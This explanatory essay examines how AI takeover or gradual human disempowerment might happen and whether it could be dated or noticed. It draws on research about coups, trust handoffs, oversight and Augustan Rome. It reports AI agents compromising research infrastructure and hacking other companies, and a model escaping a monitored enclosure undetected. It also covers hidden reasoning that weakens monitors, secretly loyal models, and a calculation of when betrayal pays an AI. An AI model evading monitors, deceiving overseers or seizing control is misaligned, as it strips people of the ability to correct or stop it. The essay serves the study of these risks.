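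The argument about culture concerns beliefs and customs as well as art. Until now an idea could spread only through people, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could spread ideas without this limit. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The example is modest because people did most of the spreading and the harm was small.

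In the milder case, Kulveit and colleagues do not expect human culture to disappear. They compare it with the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to produce more elaborate work than ever, while the surrounding society pays little attention to what those peoples want.

States have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this dependence pushed governments to be more responsive, for example by paying for schools and extending political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend on their citizens less. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the rest of the population, and their citizens usually have less say. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might come to resemble these states.

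Norway shows that a government can stop needing most of its citizens' taxes without taking away their rights, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its army, courts and ministries, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that could run those without its citizens too. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats the population too badly risks losing the support of those forces. Automated forces might not refuse. AI surveillance could also help a government break up protests before they grow.

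Elections could continue while control passed to AI. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. A parliamentary committee could investigate a decision it disliked, but it might also need AI to understand the answer.

Kulveit and colleagues think that the economy, culture and the state could weaken one another instead of keeping one another in check. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. This solves the immediate problem, but people now depend on the state for their living, and it no longer needs their taxes. Meanwhile the companies can spend their profits on lobbying, as tobacco firms did for decades. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible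 plan for stopping the process.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests why people might be unable to reverse a transfer of control to AI. Officials who rush from one visible crisis to the next hand more decisions to fast AI systems. Experts on slower problems leave or fall out of practice, so people keep their votes and formal authority but can no longer judge the AI systems' recommendations. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These numbers depend on how fast human skills decay in Sahoo's equations, so they illustrate the argument and are not a forecast.

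### Counting who decides

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, try to make this kind of loss measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision.

Their model is based on decisive coalitions. In social choice theory, a coalition within a group is decisive for one option over another if the group must choose that option whenever all the coalition's members prefer it, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left. On a committee of five that decides by simple majority, any three or more members form a decisive coalition, so there are 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 decisive coalitions, of which the ten with three members are minimal.

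Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures of who holds power: how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways AI could reduce human agency. People may lose their place in the decision (human disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain a place in it (AI enfranchisement), or AI systems may shape the options that reach the people deciding (agenda control).

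The committee of five can illustrate all of these. The table assumes a simple majority each time.

| Who sits on the committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Who is in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | Only people |
| Three people, after two seats are cut | 3 | 2 | Only people |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | Only people in 1, at least one AI in 9 |
| Five people, choosing from an AI's shortlist | 10 | 3 | Only people |

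If a five-person committee that decides by majority vote loses two seats, people still make the decision, but it takes two votes instead of three. Giving those two seats to AI systems instead would leave people with a majority, which makes the change look less drastic than it is. If the two systems are copies of the same model and always vote alike, they need only one person's vote to win, while the three people must all agree to defeat them.

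The shortlist changes none of the numbers, but it can change the outcome. Suppose the committee must decide how a city will handle appeals against its welfare decisions. There are four possible plans:

- Plan A: people decide every appeal.
- Plan B: people decide with advice from an AI system.
- Plan C: an AI system decides, and a person reviews complaints.
- Plan D: an AI system decides alone.

Two members rank the plans A, B, C, D, from best to worst. One member likes B best and two like C best, and all three prefer B to A and C to D. If the committee saw every plan, B would beat A by three votes to two, with the votes of B's and C's supporters. B would also beat C by three to two, with the votes of A's and B's supporters, and it would get at least those same three votes against D.

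The city's staff, however, have asked an AI system to cut the list to the two cheapest plans, and it sends the committee C and D. All five members prefer C to D, so the minutes record a unanimous human vote for C, which would have lost to B by three to two. The AI system has no vote, tells no lies and does what the staff asked. Its influence over the result is limited, though, because D could not win from any shortlist that included C.

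Human officials have always shaped decisions in this way, as Roman magistrates did with the assemblies. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, he says he thinks agenda control by AI is the subtlest of the three mechanisms because the excluded options are absent and people may never learn that they existed. A committee member who knows that a plan is missing can ask for it, but one who relied on the same AI system for background reading would probably not find Plan B there either.

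This also makes agenda control hard to measure. An auditor who counted coalitions only for the plans on the shortlist would find ten minimal coalitions of people, as before. To detect the change, the auditor would have to check all four plans and find that no group of members, however large, could now get B adopted. Someone independent of the AI system would therefore need to know the full list.

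In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition has one member, social choice theorists call that member a dictator. A human autocrat would also fit this definition, so detecting AI control requires knowing who belongs to the coalitions as well as how many there are. Boudreaux argues that people might not recover from an end state controlled by AI, because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of procedures would be expensive and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum human presence in important decisions and test whether people could still take over. A minimum human presence would have made no difference in the committee example, because everyone voting was already human.

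### Deliberate seizure

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues contrast it with an older worry, that AI systems might take power on purpose. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A misaligned system that could plan ahead might behave well until people could no longer retrain it or switch it off. Until then, ministers and managers would give instructions and see the system carry them out. They would appear to have effective control, and in most daily business they would have it, but the system might not carry out an instruction that conflicted with its own goals.

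People could also use AI to seize power for themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The report identifies three risk factors that could remove this protection, all of which require AI more capable than any that existed when it was published.

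One route is through an AI workforce loyal only to the head of an institution. A leader might end up with one without planning a coup. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military systems follow his orders, and officials rushing to match a rival country could approve systems with no clear rule for handling illegal orders. A democratic government would be legally in charge of these systems, but it would no longer have soldiers who might refuse to break its laws.

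Another risk factor is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the public while favouring one person's interests. According to the report, researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Testing might not reveal such a loyalty, especially if the developer understood the technology much better than the inspectors. The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might control far more capable AI than anyone else, giving them an advantage in strategy, persuasion and weapons research that no rival could match.

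If a small group of people took power in one of these ways, it would not strictly be an AI takeover, because human wishes would still settle the outcome. But most citizens would have lost control, and they might find it hard to tell the two cases apart. A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. The Forethought report warns that leaders might stage a coup with AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal, and hold power for a while before the systems took it from them.

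Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, that developers have their models audited for secret loyalties, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Such measures can reduce one risk while increasing another. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that strict government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely but could make one by the government easier. She gave an example of the reverse, in which a company secretly builds in a way to disable its systems if a government misuses them to seize power. An audit that removed every hidden loyalty would also remove that safeguard.

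### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat society as a passive recipient of technology. They describe many ways changes reinforce one another, but he finds nothing in their scenario that resists those changes. People have resisted new technology before, as when the Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and when farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

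Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance now. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data. Many of the workers whose jobs are at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier machine-breakers. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", who earn their living from the technology, and people it has displaced. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths, which would make a worldwide loss of control less likely to go smoothly.

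Jedlička's own idea is a "social singularity", an upheaval that people cause because they expect powerful AI to arrive. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. With AI, a prediction that people will lose control might instead provoke them into preventing the loss.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer. They consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that, under competition, a firm that refuses to automate loses customers and a country that refuses loses ground to its rivals. If people protested anyway, a government with AI surveillance could stop them early. Jedlička regards this point as an assumption, and it is the weakest part of the reply, since it requires the state to have automated its police before serious protests begin. But he overstates how passive people are in their account.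 They propose countermeasures, including ways to measure and strengthen human influence, which would be pointless if they thought resistance was hopeless.

Qureshi asked Hadshar why Americans would give up political rights that earlier generations had spent decades winning. Hadshar replied that she did not expect them to lose the vote. In her scenario, small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but they increasingly use AI systems from large technology companies, and those systems favour candidates who approve of the companies. Almost nobody has a job, so elections depend on which candidate promises the most generous payments. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a few people out of public view decide foreign policy and investment and influence what everyone else believes.

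This explains why there might be little open conflict at the end of the process, but it explains less about the earlier years, when many people would be losing their jobs and the payments might not have started. Strikes would still work in those years, because employers would need at least some of the strikers. Much therefore depends on whether people become angry while strikes are still effective. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified wage model, pay rises at first and collapses late, so the worst grievances would come after strikes had lost most of their effect. If large groups lose their jobs early, as Jedlička expects, resistance would begin while it could still change something.

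Jedlička makes a strong case that the process would not be smooth, but a weaker one that people would win, because the machine-breakers in his historical examples lost. He acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any upheaval.

### How much people already delegate

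Some of the most detailed evidence about delegation comes from AI companies, which use their own systems to develop new ones. In September 2026, *Research acceleration*, a report by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, estimated that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the people's total working time.

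The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), which covered the period up to October. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work that would take four to eight. In a hypothetical choice put to 101 people in a survey, the typical respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team in exchange for three months' access to the best agents. Performance depended heavily on the job. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

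OpenAI's researchers had also changed what they asked agents to do, so part of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to hand over. An agent's working time is a poor measure of the value of what it produces, and some researchers complained of the agents' poor judgement and "AI slop". When asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, the researchers credited people, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

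None of these figures measures effective control. A manager who delegates every task may still decide what the company does, as long as the staff follow instructions and the manager can tell whether they have. In the September report, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decided whether to expand, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. That arrangement is well short of a decision handoff, the point at which AI systems make the important decisions in practice. But the figures would not reveal a trust handoff, the point at which AI systems could take over if they chose, because they record only what the systems have done, and a trust handoff depends on what the systems could do.

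OpenAI's staff could still stop the work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, they temporarily shut down a service used for training. They also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the newest models meant for release. In August they restricted work on the Astra model because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI tracked fell by 59 per cent, but about 85 per cent of the lost amount moved to other models. Staff had kept control over one system, but because of pressure to use the available computers, the total was almost unchanged.

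There are also small signs of the dependence that Boudreaux and Sahoo worry about. Several OpenAI teams held sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding them. This was probably a sensible use of everyone's time, and one company's help sessions are very different from a country's courts or ministries. But it meant that fewer people practised solving those problems without AI.

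Evidence of a loss of control would have to come from disagreements, such as how often people overrule an AI recommendation and whether their decision then stands. The published figures provide little such evidence, and AI systems helped produce some of them. In September, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, where "led" meant completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings behind that estimate.

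## Whether an AI takeover could be dated or noticed

Better figures on delegation would not settle whether an AI takeover has a date. Whether anyone would notice it happening is a separate question. An AI system might gain control of a country's power grid at 3.15 one afternoon without anyone finding out for a year. Or ministers might watch their influence shrink for a decade and discuss it openly without ever being able to name the day they lost control.

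### The point of no return

People who want to prevent an AI takeover should plan around the point of no return, after which those who object can no longer change the outcome. It could come years before AI systems openly start giving orders. People working on AI risk have argued this since 2020. In one of their examples, a developer still has a very capable AI confined to its own computers, but rivals will soon build their own, nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and there is no time left to persuade the rivals to stop. In another, fairly weak AI systems make so much money that no politician can win support for slowing their development. In both cases, the point of no return could pass without any dramatic event.

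Critics reply that a point of no return depends on what people can do about the problem. A tanker might need three kilometres to stop with its own engines but only one with help from tugs. Two kilometres from the harbour wall, the crew could stop it only with the tugs' help. Similarly, an AI company's safety team might be unable to stop a takeover after March, while a government able to cut off the electricity could still stop it until September.

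People also tend to lose influence gradually, so any single date for a takeover is an approximation. Their chance of preventing one might be 60 per cent in the first year, then 50, 40, 15 and 5 per cent in the next four. A historian who looks for when prevention became less likely than failure will choose the third year. One who looks for the steepest fall will choose the fourth, and one who waits until the chance drops below 10 per cent will choose the fifth.

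The idea is still useful for planning. Someone choosing a career that will take ten years to have an effect needs a rough estimate of when it will be too late, and an error of a year or two hardly matters. But nobody could observe the date directly, because it depends on what untried interventions would have done.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, since they may still be able to replace the AI systems or revise the arrangement. In their view, the loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains. A government could list its own ways of regaining control, such as staff who can do the work, contracts it can cancel and machines it can switch off. Each might disappear in a different year, and the loss would become permanent when the last one disappeared. It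 would be hard to judge whether an option was still realistic, because a government may keep the legal right to switch off a system long after it has lost the ability to survive without it.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

In March 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, posted *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft for comment. It distinguishes a trust handoff, when AI systems could take over if they chose, from a decision handoff, when they make the important decisions in practice. The two could happen months or years apart, and humans might still be approving every decision after both.

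People already commonly hand over trust and decisions to AI models in small ways. A programmer who lets a model write most of a program is trusting it, because they may be unable to spot a security flaw that the model has planted. If they also accept nearly every design the model suggests, they have handed over decisions too.

The draft compares a decision handoff to a child king who lets his grand vizier run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, and the vizier would obey if the king objected. But anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier rather than the king.

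An observer can apply this test without waiting for the king and the vizier to quarrel. It works less well if the vizier is loyal and tries to work out what the king would want, because the observer could then predict the kingdom's policy from either mind, and it would be unclear who was in charge.

*AI 2027*, an earlier fictional scenario by the same group, shows how far apart the two handoffs might be. By September 2027 a leading American company is using an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research and its computer security. Agent-4 is secretly working against its developers. The draft puts the trust handoff at about this time. Yet for at least several months afterwards, executives and politicians keep arguing about policy and issuing orders, and the AI systems obey them. The gap is longer in the scenario's more hopeful ending, in which the company slows down and builds safer systems.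 By July 2028 one of these systems has negotiated a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The human committee in charge could object, but whenever it has objected before, the AI has explained why the committee was wrong.

Even in a fictional scenario, the September date for the point of no return is uncertain. In December 2027 Agent-4's successor could plausibly launch an open coup, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried. If they could, the point of no return had not arrived in September, at least for anyone willing to shut everything down.

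Readers of the draft raised a similar objection. One called both terms "slippery" and pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed over trust to them. By the draft's definition, a world of many competing AI systems watching one another would also count as a trust handoff, because they could take over if they all conspired. The same reader doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing over trust, and suggested asking instead how much oversight people had and how far power was concentrated in one AI. The reply conceded that the analogy was good and asked for better terms.

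Another reader proposed the term "epistemic handoff" for a president who makes every decision himself but relies entirely on briefings written by an AI. He would pass most tests of being in charge, since he reads, deliberates and signs. Such reliance makes a decision handoff even harder to date, because it can grow one subject at a time.

The objections to the wording are right, but the distinction still holds. Both handoffs are matters of degree, as the draft itself says, so a forecast that one will happen "in 2028" means little until someone specifies what degree counts. But AI systems that could seize control pose a different danger from AI systems that already run things, and an observer would have to look for the two dangers in different places. The group also expects powerful people to trust AI systems too early and hand decisions over to them too late. If so, humans would still be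 approving everything when the risk was greatest.

### A model with no handover day

In 2026 David Johnston of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a mathematical model of how people might keep or lose control over AI systems that build other AI systems. The model divides this AI labour into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, and uncooperative work, which makes the next generation harder to oversee and more likely to be uncooperative too.

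The model follows *u*, the uncooperative share of AI labour. Its main equation is:

change in *u* = 1.75 × (uncooperative share of new work − *u*)

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, with one unit passing each time the total multiplies by about 2.7. People and cooperative systems produce some uncooperative work by accident, at a rate of about 6 per cent, and the rest comes from uncooperative systems reproducing themselves. Developers find and fix part of it. The share they know how to detect is *m* ÷ (*m* + *n*), where *m* is the problems they have learned to detect and *n* is those they have not. Both grow, so developers have to keep learning to stop that share from falling.

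On the central estimates, *u* starts at 5 per cent and settles at about 25 per cent. The figures below, calculated by putting the published values into the equations, show why. They are rounded percentages of all new work.

| | At the start | Once *u* has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by accident in people's work | 5.2 | 0 |
| Produced by accident by cooperative AI | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Reproduced by uncooperative AI | 0.8 | 26.0 |
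| Found and fixed | −2.0 | −5.8 |
| Uncooperative share of new work | 5.1 | 25.1 |

Accidents are no more frequent at the end than at the start. At the start, people do five times as much work as AI, so uncooperative systems have little effect on the total. As AI labour grows and human labour does not, those systems' ability to reproduce themselves becomes the main influence on the total.

The curve does not bend when AI labour equals human labour, after about a year. If AI labour doubles every five months, *u* passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after that point and 20 per cent more than five years after it. EleutherAI concludes that no discrete handoff decides the outcome, and that people have to keep maintaining control.

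That conclusion depends partly on how the model works. It holds the accident rate and most other rates constant, which makes the curve smooth. EleutherAI acknowledges that a sudden jump in the accident rate would produce a sudden failure. The 10 per cent line that marks high risk is also arbitrary, and a line at 8 or 15 per cent would give a different date for the same events.

The 25 per cent figure depends on weak evidence, and the model is better at showing how its parts interact than at forecasting. It assumes that today's monitoring catches half of all misbehaviour, though the evidence is consistent with anything from 30 to 90 per cent. It assumes that uncooperative systems reproduce as effectively as cooperative ones. It also assumes that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it spread, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5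 per cent. The model also leaves out any response by governments or companies as things get worse, although tripling the monitoring effort would keep the share below 10 per cent.

Its most useful result is that developers would see misbehaviour increase while missing a growing share of it. At the start, the observed figure would be about 2.5 per cent, half the true figure. On the values in the table, developers would observe roughly 8 per cent once the true figure had reached 25 per cent, so they would be missing two-thirds of the misbehaviour.

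EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different values, and 35 per cent of the runs ended well, with the uncooperative share below 10 per cent. The chance of a good ending rises to 60 per cent if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour equals human labour, and falls to 29 per cent if it is higher. These percentages imply that misbehaviour was higher at that point in about four-fifths of the runs, including two-thirds of those that ended well, so seeing it rise would add little to what people already feared. Checking when AI labour is five times human labour separates the runs better, with a 79 per cent chance of a good ending if misbehaviour is no higher than today and 22 per cent if it is, but people then have less time to act.

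For every good run, there was a bad run whose rate of observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely. A low rate therefore cannot show that things are going well, though a very high one can show that they are going badly.

Historians might do better than people at the time. The model predicts that newer tests will find more misbehaviour in old AI systems, and EleutherAI finds this pattern in reports by Anthropic, which has retested older systems with improved methods. If developers preserved old systems and the settings in which they worked, later researchers could estimate how much misbehaviour there had been in a given year, though only after the estimate was needed.

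### Warning signs in offices and ministries

Most ministries do not build AI, so they need signs they can check in their own work. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He stresses trends over single measurements, because each decision to delegate may be sensible and there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose control.

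The override rate is the easiest measure to count, but it is probably also the easiest to misread. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 40 are bad, and officials overrule 30 of the bad ones. A year later the system makes only four bad recommendations a month, and officials overrule three. The override rate has fallen from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but officials still catch three-quarters of the mistakes. The rate would also have fallen to 0.3 per cent if the system had kept making 40 mistakes and tired officials had caught only three. A steady rate proves little either, since officials could be correcting the wording of letters and approving everything important without scrutiny.

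An agency could separate these cases by planting errors among the recommendations and counting how many its staff caught. That would work for welfare appeals or tax assessments, but not for questions such as whether to sign a treaty, which have no agreed right answer to compare with the AI's advice.

The time people have for each decision is a better sign of whether they could disagree with an AI than of whether they do. An official who reviews 70 cases in a seven-hour day has six minutes for each, and one who reviews 420 has one minute. No one can study a complicated file in a minute, though that may be enough for an undisputed renewal. A minister with a month to decide may be no freer to disagree if an AI wrote every paper she reads in that time.

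The scope of an AI's formal authority can be a misleading guide to its influence. Twenty departments might each use an AI system for one narrow task and report that its authority was limited. If all twenty systems ran on the same model, that model's preferences or mistakes would affect the whole government. An AI adviser with no formal authority could have more influence than any of these systems.

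RAND is also developing "agency audits", which governments, companies or researchers could use to estimate how each new model would affect human decision-making. Existing tests assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An audit on the day of release would miss many of the important effects, because organisations often find new uses for a model afterwards. So Moon and Boudreaux also want governments to record over many years how many people belong to the groups that can settle a decision.

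Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before consulting an AI, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. He also sometimes treats convenience as a warning sign. These are sensible habits for one person, but an agency could hardly use convenience as a measure, since good products are convenient too.

### Whether people can see what AI systems are doing

These signs concern people's behaviour, but people also have to be able to watch an AI system to know whether it is working against them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors, which are often AI models themselves, examine a system's actions and the reasoning it writes down while it works.

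*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for AISI, draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Much of today's oversight depends on features that developers might not keep, such as written reasoning that people can read. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that existing methods largely work well on current systems, but that some loss of oversight "could go unnoticed" because developers do not routinely track many of the features behind those methods.

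In a follow-up on 2 December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the student about six minutes. When a model can do this much without written reasoning, a monitor that reads that reasoning has less evidence of what the model is doing.

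In a separate experiment, researchers told models to try to get out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only their actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This was the weakest enclosure in the experiment, and the researchers used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. Even so, the model refused to try in 64 per cent of the test runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complicated actions.

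In 96 per cent of the runs of a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 also considered whether it was being tested. It may not have behaved differently as a result, but if a model can usually tell when it might be in a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The experts interviewed for the May report already disagreed about how much staged temptations of this kind reveal.

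The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The findings also affect the date of a trust handoff, which depends partly on whether people would catch AI systems in time. Worse monitoring brings that date closer, even if no AI system has changed its aims or done anything wrong. It also makes it harder for people to notice that the date is approaching.

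Companies can respond by restricting what AI systems can reach, as developers quickly did after AI agents broke out of tests and reached real computer systems in the summer of 2026. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and that containment is impossible without detection.

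### Whether failures would give warning

The incidents of that summer are also the best evidence that people would notice. AI systems pursued goals that their supervisors would not have approved, and some hacked into other companies. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that they left a great deal of evidence in their written reasoning and in computer records, and that current systems still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do. In one case he links to, a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the incident three minutes later, but stopping the agent took two and a half hours.

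Institutions also reacted to what they noticed. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests of hacking ability, tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

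There is reason to expect more warnings of this kind, because developers now replace their models every few months. A model that expected to be retrained or retired might act early and clumsily, since it would lose its chance by waiting. Earlier writers on AI risk often imagined instead a single system that would behave perfectly until it was sure of winning.

In EleutherAI's model, a sudden increase in uncooperative work would make observed misbehaviour jump, because the new systems would need time to get better at hiding it. Even if monitors caught only a tenth of it, a rise in the true rate from 5 to 50 per cent would lift the observed rate from 0.5 to 5 per cent, and a tenfold increase is hard to overlook. By the same argument, a slow enough change might cause no such jump.

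*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that opposes building superintelligent AI, rejects this reassurance. It argues that a clear disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, because an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a mistake that let people stop it. This is persuasive about an AI that capable, but less so about the systems that come before it. An incident with a weak system is still evidence of whether a company can control what it builds, and the website urges people to act on the warnings they already have.

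Early warnings may be easy to dismiss, because a weak system that tries something sinister usually looks incompetent and sometimes funny. *Warning shots*, a forum essay, describes a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as a milder warning that could still draw attention to the danger. It cautions that a warning is far from guaranteed before an incident that kills everyone. Another essay, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, points out that a crisis may lead to new policy only if somebody has a workable response ready. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has tried to prepare for this with a framework, introduced in its *Q&A* (2026), for tracking such warnings and passing them to policymakers before the point of no return.

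In *AI 2027*, a fictional company is warned about its AI, Agent-4, in time. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them and write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. A joint committee of company and government representatives then votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The scenario is fiction, so the vote is not evidence of what a real committee would do. But the committee's reasons are ordinary, and it knew almost everything a later historian would think it needed to know.

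There is least reason to expect warnings when people hand over control lawfully and gradually, because there may be no failed attempt to alert them. A city that lets AI decide more of its welfare appeals each year may see fewer errors, shorter queues and no incidents. A scandal might persuade the council to hire human reviewers again, but after ten years without one, hiring them would look like a waste of money.

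## How far the Augustan case supports the comparison

Romans in 27 BC knew who was in charge without having to look for warning signs. Octavian had beaten Antony in a battle that everyone had heard about, then paraded through the city for three days. Any comparison with AI has to start from that victory, because it makes Rome good evidence on some points but poor evidence on others.

### A victory that everyone saw

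War made Augustus the ruler of Rome, but his legal position took more than twenty-five years to match his actual power. Historians know the year of nearly every vote in that period but still disagree about when the Republic ended. If AI systems gained control through thousands of contracts and office routines, the change would probably be even harder to date.

The case gives much less support to the idea that AI systems could seize control unseen. It would be parallel only if Octavian had taken over the legions while the senators still believed they were in command.

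Over several decades, Roman soldiers came to depend on their generals more than on the Senate, and no battle or vote marked the shift. Someone defending the comparison could cite this change, but Sulla exposed it when he marched on Rome in 88 BC, fifty-seven years before Actium. The Romans therefore noticed the change but did too little about it.

Rome also has no clear example of lawful delegation alone transferring supreme power. The assemblies gave Pompey enormous commands in 67 and 66 BC, and he dismissed his army when he came home in 62. The later changes to elections were gradual and lawful, but Augustus had already controlled most of the army for thirty years when he made the first of them. The settlement therefore best matches what might happen after AI systems had become too strong to stop, as people adjusted their offices to the new situation. It is a weaker guide to how the systems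 would become that strong.

### Sharp moments in a slow change

Some people find a gradual transition reassuring because there might never be a time when an AI system would gain by betraying people. A system that betrayed them early would fail because they could still stop it, and one that waited would get most of what it wanted anyway.

The Republic ended so slowly that historians' dates for its end span 121 years. But within that period, Octavian marched on Rome in 43 BC without knowing whether its garrison would join him, and he risked his fleet at Actium in 31 BC. He would probably have died if he had lost either time. A change can be gradual for a historian who follows the offices and still depend on a few days' fighting for the people involved.

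The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out when such a gamble would be rational for an AI. It depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much the AI wants the prize, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how bad failure would be, and how content it is with behaving itself. Leaving aside the dislike of the means, the gamble pays if

*p* × success + (1 − *p*) × failure > carrying on as before,

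where *p* is the chance of success. Suppose success is worth 100 and failure 0. Someone whose present position is worth 60 should gamble only if the odds are better than 60 per cent. If that position falls to 20, odds of just over 20 per cent are enough. If failure is much worse, say −100, the same person needs odds above 60 per cent again.

In 43 BC the Senate honoured Decimus Brutus and passed over Octavian, but left Octavian in command of an army. His existing position was now worth less to him, so rebellion became more attractive without becoming less likely to succeed, which is close to the worst combination. Carlsmith thinks that discussions of AI pay too little attention to mixed remedies, in which people partly shape what an AI wants and partly shape its options. The Senate might have kept Octavian loyal for longer with a better offer, though nobody knows what he would have accepted.

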